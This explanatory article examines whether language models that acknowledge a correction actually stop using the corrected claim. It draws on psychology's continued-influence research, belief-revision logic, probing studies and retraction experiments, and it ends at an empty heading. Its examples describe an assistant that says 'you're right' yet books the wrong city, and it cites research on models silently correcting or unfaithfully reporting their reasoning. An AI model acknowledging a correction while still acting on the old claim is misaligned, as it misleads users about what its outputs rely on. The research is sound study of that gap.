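# Stated corrections and actual belief updating in language models

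## Saying a claim is wrong and ceasing to use it

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing a text, one word or word fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which also operate other software to do things like search a website, edit a file or buy a ticket. People regularly correct these systems because the model got a fact wrong, the user misspoke earlier, or the facts have changed. The model will often reply that the user is right, but it may still use the original claim afterwards.

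Suppose a user in Paris tells an assistant that their Thursday meeting is in Lyon. A few messages later, the user writes that this was a mistake and the meeting is in Geneva. The assistant replies, "Thank you, Geneva." After discussing slides and a dinner, the user asks for a train on Thursday morning without naming a city, and the assistant buys a ticket to Lyon.

"The meeting is in Lyon" is the *old claim*, the statement that somebody has since corrected, withdrawn or replaced. The user's later message is the *correction*. A correction can also be an observation, such as the assistant opening a calendar and finding Geneva there, or a step in training, as long as it states or implies that the old claim is wrong or out of date. "Thank you, Geneva" is the *acknowledgment*, the model's own statement that the old claim no longer holds. If the user had written only "forget Lyon, they're moving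 it", that would have been a *retraction* without a replacement, though some retractions do supply one.

An output *relies* on a claim if it would have been different had the model not taken the claim to be true. The ticket relies on the old claim because an assistant that took Geneva to be the destination would have bought a different one. The word "Lyon" alone doesn't prove reliance, since trains from Paris to Geneva leave from a station called Gare de Lyon, and a correct itinerary may mention it.

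An *update* is a change after which the model relies on the corrected information wherever it matters, including where nobody mentions it. The assistant failed on that last condition, because the request for a train contained no reminder. Nor does a changed answer always amount to an update: *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models often drop a correct answer along with one withdrawn reason for it, although other evidence still supports the answer. To speak of a model's belief, in this vocabulary, is to speak of what its outputs depend on, and it commits nobody to a view about whether the model experiences anything. (Logicians have formal theories of rational revision, and experimenters have several measures of reliance, but the plain definitions will do for a start.)

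### Four combinations

A model can acknowledge a correction or not, and it can go on relying on the old claim or not.

| | Stops relying on the old claim | Still relies on the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledges the correction** | "Thank you, Geneva", then a ticket to Geneva | "Thank you, Geneva", then a ticket to Lyon |
| **Does not acknowledge it** | No word about the mistake, then a ticket to Geneva | No word about it, or an insistence on Lyon, then a ticket to Lyon |

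A model that ignores a correction altogether is easy to catch if someone checks, but models often fail to detect that anything is wrong. *RITE* (October 2026) tests shopping agents using tools that return a wrong value without an error message. In its "implicit" condition, the models detected the problem in only 21 to 34 percent of runs, depending on the model.

The same test has cases that resemble the Lyon ticket. Agents that noticed an error often failed to query its source again. Some queried the source and obtained usable data, but did not carry it through to the final answer. In one pattern, a model started with the recovered figure and later replaced it with its own rule of thumb. The match is loose because these agents were shopping and nobody was correcting them in conversation, but they showed the same gap between noticing an error and acting on it.

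In the silent case, a model stops using a wrong claim without ever admitting the error. This can happen in arithmetic, where many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) sorted recoveries from errors in such chains into those where the model identifies the error and those where the right answer appears without any mention of it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the chains. On grade-school math problems, DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes reached the correct final answer without correcting the planted error in the text in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. On a harder set of problems, they recovered silently in 41 to 59 percent of cases.

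Numbers like these could arise because the model had seen the problem before and remembered the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism* rejects that explanation for its own results, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives reason for some caution. It searched for errors that models make and then silently correct, and found none beyond cases where the test questions had probably leaked into the training data. The two findings can both be right, since a model may recover more easily from an error inserted by a researcher than from one it made itself. Either way, whether a model apologizes for an error is weak evidence of whether it still holds the old claim.

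### Where a correction can sit

A language model uses the text so far (the *context*, *c*) and the numbers it learned in training (the *weights*, θ) to compute a probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*w* | *c*) for every possible next word *w*. A correction can change these probabilities only by changing the context or the weights.

The context is everything the model reads when it answers: the conversation so far, the instructions of whoever runs the service, documents, and results from tools. A correction typed into a chat is added to the context, but the old claim stays there too. If a user writes "the meeting is in Lyon", then "sorry, Geneva", and later asks for a train, the model reads both lines and has to give the later one precedence when it picks a destination. The correction can affect any later answer in that conversation, but by itself it cannot affect other conversations. In a very long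 conversation it may be lost, because many applications cut or summarize old messages to save space. A summary that keeps "meeting in Lyon, Thursday" and drops the correction leaves the model with only the old claim.

Many assistants also keep a *stored memory*, a file or database of notes that outlasts the conversation. The software saves "meeting in Geneva" and copies the note into the context of a later chat. The note has no effect until then, since the model reads only its context. Memory can carry a correction into a later conversation with the same user, which the original chat cannot, but it adds new ways to fail. The assistant may never write the note. It may also save the new note without removing an older one that contains "Lyon", and the search that selects notes may then retrieve the older one.

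A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training has set. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the mismatch, and makes those changes. An ordinary chat service uses the weights without changing them. One set of weights typically serves many users, so if one user's remark did change them, it would change everyone else's assistant too. A developer may later train a new version of the model on users' conversations, where its terms allow, but one remark about Geneva would be a tiny part of the data.

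This hardly matters for the meeting, because the weights never contained its location, but it matters for public facts. Suppose a model learned in training that a certain person runs a company, and that person has since resigned. A user who points this out adds one sentence to the context that conflicts with what the weights hold, and has to repeat the correction in the next conversation unless a stored note supplies it. Changing the weights requires editing them directly or training the model further, and the change affects every conversation, including those where it does damage.

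A language model turns its context into a next word through its *hidden states*, the numerical activity inside it as it processes each word. Researchers read hidden states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to pick out one piece of information, such as whether the model is treating a statement as true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states and watching whether behavior changes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies both methods to models that have just given a wrong answer. Steering a model toward treating its answer as correct suppressed admissions of error, and steering it the other way strongly promoted them. An admission can therefore depend on whether the model internally treats its answer as correct,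 and not only on politeness. These are findings about admitting the error, and it is a separate question whether the model then stops using the old claim in its later work.

### The human precedent

Psychologists found a similar split in people long before anyone could look for it in language models. They call it the continued influence effect. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a review of the field by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), defines it as false information continuing to shape people's reasoning after they have received a correction and accepted the correction as true.

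*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) describes the classic experiments. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Everyone then answered questions about the fire. Those who had read the false report drew more inferences from it than the control group did, and an immediate correction helped no more than a late one.

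In an earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) describe an experiment of this design in detail. They gave 64 students a booklet of 13 messages, one per page, and told them not to turn back. According to the fifth message, the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One group read the correction on the next page, and another group read it six pages after that. The students then wrote a summary from memory, spent ten minutes on unrelated work, and answered a questionnaire. It had ten questions about stated facts, ten that required inference ("What could have caused the explosions?"), and two about whether the reader had noticed any correction or contradiction. A coder who did not know which group each student belonged to counted the answers that were consistent with careless storage.

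Nearly everyone remembered the correction, including 90.9 percent of those who read it at once and all of those who read it late. Yet these two groups averaged 4.0 and 3.5 inferences from careless storage, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Leaving out the few who had forgotten the correction did not change the pattern. People in the control group had never heard of paint or gas in the closet but still gave some answers of that kind, so only the excess over 1.3 counts as influence from the old claim.

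The immediate correction was meant to distinguish between two explanations. People might draw conclusions from the false report while they still believe it and later fail to find them all, or they might return to the report itself when answering a question, even after the correction. Students who read the correction on the next page had little time to draw conclusions, but they did no better. Johnson and Seifert took this as evidence that people also retrieve and use the discredited information after the correction, but acknowledged that they had not directly measured what readers inferred before it.

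Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, proposed that people go back to a report they know to be false because without it the story lacks a cause. When the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street, readers remembered them but hardly used them (1.13 inferences on average, against 3.40 for readers of the corrected closet story). In a second experiment, with 81 students, readers given a bare denial made 4.14 inferences, almost as many as the 4.32 made by readers who never saw a correction. When the denial came with evidence of arson, the figure fell to 2.60, close to the 2.10 of people who had read only about arson. Even then, readers mentioned the paint and gas about as often as before. Anyone testing a language model should keep in mind a result from the paper's first experiment, in which 64.5 percent of readers across the groups referred to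 the flammable materials at least once as if they were real, but only 13.1 percent named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers and multiple-choice questions, and found the effect again, but smaller. The groups differed by 0.69 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.08 to 1.29), compared with 1.52 in the original. In two experiments from *Comparing the Use of Open and Closed Questions* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019), the control group also read a message that mentioned the paint and gas, but only to deny their presence. The two groups then referred to the materials equally often. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence, but Laurent and colleagues point out that it could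 equally mean the correction had worked.

The story also matters a good deal. *Does Explaining the Origins of Misinformation Improve the Effectiveness of a Given Correction?* reports the share of readers who acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false information at least once. Depending on the wording of the correction, that share was 50 to 81 percent for the warehouse fire story, but only 18 to 25 percent for a story about a van crash. The warehouse fire, the story used most often in this field, seems to make false information unusually hard to correct. Ecker and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that corrections reduce reliance on false information but frequently fail to eliminate it.

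The same design can be used with language models. Researchers can give a model a claim with consequences, correct the claim, and ask directly whether it is true. They can then set a task that depends on the claim without naming it, and compare the result with that of a model that never read the claim. The second task is needed because the students of 1992 would have looked fully corrected if they had only been asked directly.

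The explanation does not apply as easily to language models. Ecker and colleagues describe theories of human memory in which a false report and its correction both persist and compete, so a cue can bring back one without the other. The students could not turn back to reread earlier pages, but a model in the middle of a conversation has both statements in its context each time it writes a word, so forgetting in the human sense is a poor explanation for why it would still buy the ticket to Lyon. It may have learned from human writing to continue a story in a certain way, or learned in training that users like to read "you're right", or it may give too much weight to an early statement for reasons with no human counterpart. A model could also do much better than people. The human research still offers a prediction that experimenters can test on a model, which is that it should use the old claim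 more after a bare withdrawal ("not Lyon") than after a correction that supplies a replacement ("not Lyon, Geneva").

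## What would show that a belief has changed

Logicians, like the psychologists who studied the warehouse fire, distinguish between removing a claim and replacing it with another. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of rational belief change in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading *K* as what a person is committed to believing.

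Three operations change the set:

- *Expansion*, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other sentences that *p* no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever contradicts it. It amounts to giving up the denial of *p* and then adding *p*: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

Suppose the user with the Thursday meeting writes, "I was only guessing about Lyon, ignore that." This calls for contraction. The assistant should stop assuming the meeting is in Lyon but keep Lyon as a possibility, and if it has to book a train, it should ask where to. "The meeting isn't in Lyon" calls for revision, because the assistant has to add a new belief, that the meeting is not in Lyon. "It's in Geneva" adds a replacement as well. An assistant that treats the first message like the second also fails,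 because it rules out a city that may turn out to be right.

Under AGM, a rational believer also gives up no more than the new information requires and, where there is a choice, keeps the beliefs that explain most. Many logicians think one of its rules, called recovery, takes this too far. It says that if you remove a belief and later restore it, everything you lost along with it must come back. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book was a novel, and drops the belief that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery would require the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, which would be odd. This is a practical risk for a language model, because the novel's version would still be in its context when the subject came up again.

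### Keeping track of reasons

How someone should respond to a correction depends on why they hold their beliefs, and a list of those beliefs doesn't include the reasons. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if, and only if, her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote yes and Bob now expects her to vote no, and neither has made a mistake. Two language models that agree before a correction may likewise be right to give different answers after it, so a tester has to know the reasons for the first answers. Testers usually solve this by writing the reasons into the prompt.

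The computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program in 1979, the truth maintenance system, that stores each statement with a list of justifications. It labels a statement "in", meaning believed, while at least one justification holds, and "out" otherwise.

Suppose the assistant has concluded that the user needs a hotel room in Geneva on Thursday night for two reasons. The user has a dinner that ends after the last train, and a breakfast meeting there on Friday. If the user cancels the dinner, a truth maintenance system would remove the first justification but keep the conclusion, because the second still holds. If the breakfast were cancelled too, the system would mark the conclusion "out", meaning that it had no reason left to think the user needs a room, not that it had a reason to think they don't.

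A language model has no built-in component that keeps a list like this. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* points out that a symbolic program excludes the withdrawn premise and recomputes the consequences, while a language model still has that premise and its own earlier answer in its context and is not guaranteed to reassess them.

Real corrections also determine less about what a model should believe than the logic suggests. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with treating changes to a model's weights as belief revision, and several also apply to corrections in conversation. A denial often fits many possible worlds. For example, being told that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where they live instead. What follows from a new fact can also depend on background beliefs,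 so a conclusion that surprises the tester may be reasonable given the model's other beliefs. The datasets used to test edits usually give the new fact without a source, but a model that talks to untrustworthy users ought to doubt some of what they write.

The "success" rule in the AGM theory of belief revision requires a believer to accept every new sentence. Logicians have since developed variants in which the believer may refuse. A model that keeps its old claim after an implausible correction may have been right to do so, so a fair test needs a correction that the model has good reason to accept.

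### Whether a model has beliefs at all

All of this assumes that there is a believer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat assistant only plays a character, and that it makes little sense to speak literally of its beliefs. Their best example is a game of twenty questions. When asked to think of an object, the model doesn't pick one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and names an object that fits when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a more recent form of the idea, in which training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model learns to simulate.

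On this view, "Thank you, Geneva" is what a polite assistant would write next, and nobody should expect it to reveal a stored belief about the meeting. But the user still ends up in Lyon, and Shanahan and colleagues themselves allow that the difference between acting and playing at acting becomes "a little moot" once a system can send email. Their argument also mainly concerns models before they are trained further to become commercial assistants. Hase and colleagues note that this further training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which some philosophers consider enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They add that nobody knows how far the effect goes. When an edit fails to carry over to related questions, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating different authors in different contexts.

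In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models take on the beliefs of characters they play. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They used a probe to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an aether, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Instructions alone made Llama identify as the character in every test but barely changed the probe scores. Training it on 300 question-and-answer pairs in character raised the scores by only 0.05, and a more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, came from training that makes a model broadly malicious, and it was measured on different statements, which deny or praise historical atrocities.

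A model can talk like Darwin while its internal representation of the facts stays mostly the same. That supports the view that much of what a model writes is performance, but also suggests there is something beneath the performance to measure. The performance and the internal representation aren't completely separate, since false statements that the character would have believed kept higher scores than those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something close to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

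In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for judging whether a probe has found a belief, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means it is logically consistent and stays the same when a question is reworded. *Uniformity* means the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject. *Use* means the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, when producing its output.

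None of these criteria is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that a probe's accuracy fell from above 80 percent on common facts to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" may pass the same checks as one that tracks "this is true". They also report weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false inside a model can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

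Of the four criteria, use is the closest to reliance, and testing it requires an intervention. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, a model that uses this representation should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain. But the four criteria apply to a belief at one moment, and judging a correction requires comparing the model's beliefs before and after it. On the usual Bayesian view, a reasoner who learns *E* should replace the old probabilities *P*<sub>0</sub> with *P*<sub>0</sub>(· | *E*), the old probabilities conditional on *E*. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model has to meet any such condition before it makes sense to credit it with beliefs.

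Hase and colleagues doubt that language models have learned to revise their beliefs, because predicting the next word in a fixed body of text doesn't require a model to take in new facts over time and adjust the old ones. They mention one sign to the contrary: models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. They also point out that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can assign the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80 percent, or it can assign a probability near 100 percent to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure". A correction may change one of these without changing the other.

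### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach defines belief by a model's behavior rather than its internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a definition under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behavior. It also raises the difficulty that a model's beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals.

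Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They took 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They gave a model 16 prompts for each case. In three, the model had to state the likelihood as a number, a range or a verbal rating, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

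If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, one number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it *z*, between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability of answering yes to decision *j* follows

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> logit(*z*), with β<sub>*j*</sub> > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The condition on β<sub>*j*</sub> means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated α<sub>*j*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub> for each prompt on one set of cases. On new cases they hid the 13 decisions, worked out *z* from the three likelihood answers, and used it to predict the decisions. Then they did the same in reverse.

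For a hypothetical patient with *z* = 0.25, a perfectly consistent model would screen if told to screen at a probability of 20 percent or more, but not if the threshold were 33.3 percent. It would also accept a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, because that bet breaks even at 20 percent.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They report AUCs above 0.90 for the most capable ones. An AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no, so guessing would score 0.5. On a related measure that also covers answers other than yes or no, the capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over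 90 percent of the predictive performance. The weaker models were much less predictable, and often accepted a bet only at better odds than they accepted for the same choice worded differently.

This is the best evidence so far that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do, at least in decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant every result and still deny that it amounts to belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws a weaker conclusion from a similar study of four model families. It finds that simple models of behavior predict new choices well, but that the overall pattern is neither random behavior nor "fully articulated belief".

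The main limitation for studying corrections is that none of the 16 prompts contains one. Each asks for a single answer about a fixed set of facts. A model could be consistent on these prompts but become inconsistent when the facts change, giving direct answers that fit a low *z* and decisions that fit a high one. The method could detect this, because no single value of *z* would fit both. The results are a reason to expect a smaller gap between answers and decisions after a correction in stronger models, but they don't measure that gap.

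It is also unclear whether *z* is a belief of the model in general or only of the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same patient case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This suggests that a model's belief about a patient depends substantially on the text of the conversation, as well as on the model's weights.

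### Measuring remaining reliance

Whatever one calls the thing that changes, a tester can measure how much of the old claim's effect survives. This takes three sets of runs on the same task. In the first, the model reads the old claim and no correction. In the second it reads both. In the third nobody ever makes the claim, and if the correction supplies a replacement, these runs contain it from the start, as the control group in the warehouse experiment learned at once that the closet was empty. Let *U*, *C* and *N* be the rates of outputs that fit the old claim in the uncorrected, corrected and never-claimed runs. Then

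remaining reliance = (*C* − *N*) / (*U* − *N*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant books Lyon in 80 percent of uncorrected runs, in 30 percent of corrected runs, and in 10 percent of runs where nobody placed the meeting there. Remaining reliance is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29 percent, so the correction has removed about 71 percent of the old claim's effect. The 30 percent booking rate in corrected runs is close to remaining reliance only by coincidence, because it also counts tickets to Lyon that the assistant would have bought without the old claim.

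To derive the formula, suppose that in a share *r* of corrected runs the model behaves as if nobody had corrected it, and in the rest as if it had never read the claim. Then *C* = *rU* + (1 − *r*)*N*, and solving for *r* gives the ratio above. If a correction instead weakens the influence of the Lyon claim in every run without removing it, the ratio still measures the average effect, but not a share of runs.

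A value of 0 means that the corrected model behaves like one that never saw the claim, and 1 means that the correction made no difference. The value is above 1 if the correction strengthens the claim's effect, and negative if the model avoids Lyon more than it would have without seeing the claim. The ratio becomes unreliable when the old claim had little effect. If *U* is 0.15 and *N* is 0.10, a change in *C* from 0.12 to 0.14 doubles the result from 40 to 80 percent. Even in the first illustration, with 100 runs of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 43 percent.

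*N* is easy to obtain when the claim appears only in the conversation. It is much harder when the claim is in the weights, because the tester would need a copy of the model that had never learned it. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by training a language model from scratch on generated sentences, so they know all of its training data and can calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from a new fact.

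### What to ask after the correction

The result also depends on the task. A *direct question*, such as "Where is my meeting?", asks about the claim itself. It directs the model to the relevant lines of the conversation, so a correct answer shows that the model can use the correction when asked about it. The readers of the warehouse story could pass this kind of test and still reason from the old claim.

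A *presupposing question* takes the old claim for granted, as in "Which hotel is closest to my meeting in Lyon?" A model that has updated should point out that the meeting is in Geneva. If it recommends a hotel in Lyon, it may still be relying on the old claim, or it may be deferring to a user who seems to have changed plans again. Never-claimed runs, in which the model has only ever read "Geneva", help distinguish the two. If the model recommends a hotel in Lyon in those runs too, the wording of the question is enough to explain the answer.

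The third kind is a *neutral task*, which mentions neither version, such as "Book me a train for Thursday morning." This comes closest to the definition of an update, because the prompt neither reminds the model of the correction nor pushes it back toward Lyon. It is also the hardest to score. The task must have a different result depending on the city, and a reply such as "Where would you like to go?" relies on neither version. That reply may be ordinary caution, so a tester needs a separate category for it rather than counting it as a failure to update.

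Results from Sturgeon and colleagues show that a test that only challenges a model's belief can miss much of that belief's influence on its reasoning. They tested whether models would defend their historical characters' false beliefs when told that many experts disagree, and whether they would reason from those beliefs when asked a further question whose answer depended on them. After training on 300 question-and-answer pairs, Llama defended the character's beliefs 14.2 percent of the time but reasoned from them 34.5 percent of the time. After the more thorough character training, the figures were 62.3 and 70.1 percent.

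### Two averages and one conversation

The average rates at which a model acknowledges corrections and applies them don't determine how often it acknowledges a correction without applying it. Suppose a model acknowledges the correction in 90 of 100 conversations and applies it in 60. It then fails to apply the correction in 40 conversations and fails to acknowledge it in 10. If all 10 are among the 40, the model acknowledges the correction without applying it in 30 conversations. If none are, it does so in all 40. The share is therefore between 30 and 40 percent, and subtracting one rate from the other gives only the minimum.

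In general, if a model acknowledges corrections at rate *a* and applies them at rate *b*, the share of corrections it acknowledges but does not apply lies between the larger of 0 and *a* − *b* and the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. The range is narrow in the first example only because acknowledgment is so common. If both rates were 60 percent, subtracting one from the other would give 0, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 40 percent.

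To narrow the range further, the tester has to record both outcomes for each conversation. But a direct question about the meeting would remind the model of the correction just before the booking. With a language model, the tester can avoid this by copying the conversation as it stood after the acknowledgment, then putting the direct question to one copy and the neutral task to another. Herrmann and Levinstein say that being able to restart easily from the same state is one advantage of studying models instead of people. The tester still has to compare the joint figure with runs in which the old claim was never made, because an assistant that sometimes books the wrong city anyway will produce some acknowledgments followed by wrong tickets by chance.

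## Experiments that withdraw a claim during a conversation

The most direct way to test a correction is to give a model some reasons for an answer, withdraw one of them, and ask the question again. Park, Lim and Choi did this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) with ten open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and all are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

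In the simplest of the four tasks, the model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws "B has priority" and asks again who should be chosen. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, A and B swap scores, so the first answer is still B but the correct answer after the withdrawal is A.

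The models got almost every first answer right. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 percent of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of those where it should stay the same.

A model could produce this pattern without ever comparing all three scores. It could take "withdraw B's priority" to mean that B is no longer a candidate, and pick the better of the other two. It would then be right whenever the answer should change, because B never has the top score in those cases, and wrong whenever the answer should stay. OLMo 3 7B came very close to this, with 98.9 percent accuracy when the answer should change and 0.2 percent when it should stay. Some models made the mistake explicit when asked for a brief reason. In one case, the candidate who had lost priority scored 837 and the runner-up scored 774, but two Gemma models chose the runner-up for having "the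 highest score at 774".

So a changed answer can be a reaction to the word "withdraw" rather than a reassessment. A truth maintenance system would have kept B, since the score still justifies that choice. In the cases that called for a change, at most 6.9 percent of the answers can have relied on the withdrawn priority. If Park, Lim and Choi had tested only those cases, this would have looked like excellent updating. But a model that drops B for no reason also picks the wrong person, as does one that still relies on a priority B no longer has.

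Results varied widely between models around the average of 46.7 percent. Qwen3 32B kept the right answer in 97.8 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 91.1 percent. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but Qwen3 14B (17.1 percent) did worse than Qwen3 4B (29.2 percent). A current model may well do this task easily. The harder tasks are a better test of whether the problem goes away as models become more capable, and Qwen3 32B was far from reliable on them.

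### Logic problems and moving people

Two of the other tasks use problems from the logic collections FOLIO and ProofWriter. In a typical problem, the premises are that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher, and the model must decide whether Milo is an animal. The answer is still "True" if the user withdraws the premise about Anna, but becomes "Unknown" if the user withdraws "Milo is a cat". In ProofWriter, a conclusion can also have two separate derivations, so that it still follows from one when the other loses a premise.

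The fourth task, from the bAbI collection, is about where people are. Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the report about the kitchen, she is still in the garden, but if the user withdraws the one about the garden, the best answer is the kitchen.

The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the ten models. In the last two columns, the models wrote a brief reason before answering the second time.

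| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

On FOLIO, the models scored higher after a withdrawal than before it when the answer should change, but only half as high when it should stay the same. The right answer after a change is always "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" after every withdrawal will score well on those cases. When the answer should stay the same, even Qwen3 32B kept it only 40.8 percent of the time. These figures deserve some caution because Park, Lim and Choi made their 500 test cases by varying just 24 original problems.

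The pattern reverses on bAbI, where the models did worse when the answer should change. One likely reason is that the model has to go back to an earlier report and name a different room, so it would be wrong to drop the old answer and reply "unknown".

Writing a brief reason helped on every task, especially when the answer should not change, but the gains varied between models. On the candidate task, Qwen3 14B rose from 17.1 to 97.5 percent in those cases, while Mistral 7B rose from 5.4 to 9.0 percent. Gemma 3 4B became much better at keeping a right answer (61.7 to 97.5 percent) but worse at changing a wrong one (55.8 to 43.2 percent).

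### Telling a model to reconsider, and training it to

Park, Lim and Choi tested whether explaining what a withdrawal means would help five of the models keep the right answer, and found that it helped little. Averaged over the four tasks, the models kept the right answer in 41.9 percent of cases without any extra instruction. Telling them to judge from the remaining evidence raised this to 45.2 percent. The figure was 43.7 percent with another set of instructions that included the sentence "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred". It was 43.3 percent with general advice to read carefully and be accurate, so part of the small gain may come from asking for care of any kind.

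The models' own earlier answers don't seem to explain the failure on the candidate task either. When researchers blocked the model from drawing directly on its first answer as it began its second, accuracy in the cases where the answer should not have changed rose by only 0.9 points. Blocking the original evidence in the same way lowered it by 12.3 points. This is only a rough test, because information from the blocked text could still reach the answer through other parts of the conversation.

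Further training, known as finetuning, worked far better. Park, Lim and Choi finetuned the same five models on examples of one task at a time. In cases where the answer should stay the same, accuracy on the trained task rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the candidate task rose from 17.1 to 99.8 percent.

Very little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Models trained only on the candidate task gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI when the answer should stay. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 16.4 to 5.6 percent on FOLIO. A model that had learned to check what still supports a conclusion should have improved more on other problems of the same kind. The training seems more likely to have mostly taught the models how to handle each particular task.

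A correct answer after the withdrawal also doesn't show what the answer is based on. A model that answers "B" may have compared the scores, or it may have ignored the withdrawal. The matching cases distinguish these possibilities on average, but not in any single conversation. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that testing a belief requires checking both the current answer and how the belief responds to new evidence, because the same answer can rest on different evidence. In the candidate task, the user could next report that B's score was really 6. A model that now relies on the scores should switch to A, while one that still relies on the withdrawn priority would stay with B.

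### Earlier tests and their successors

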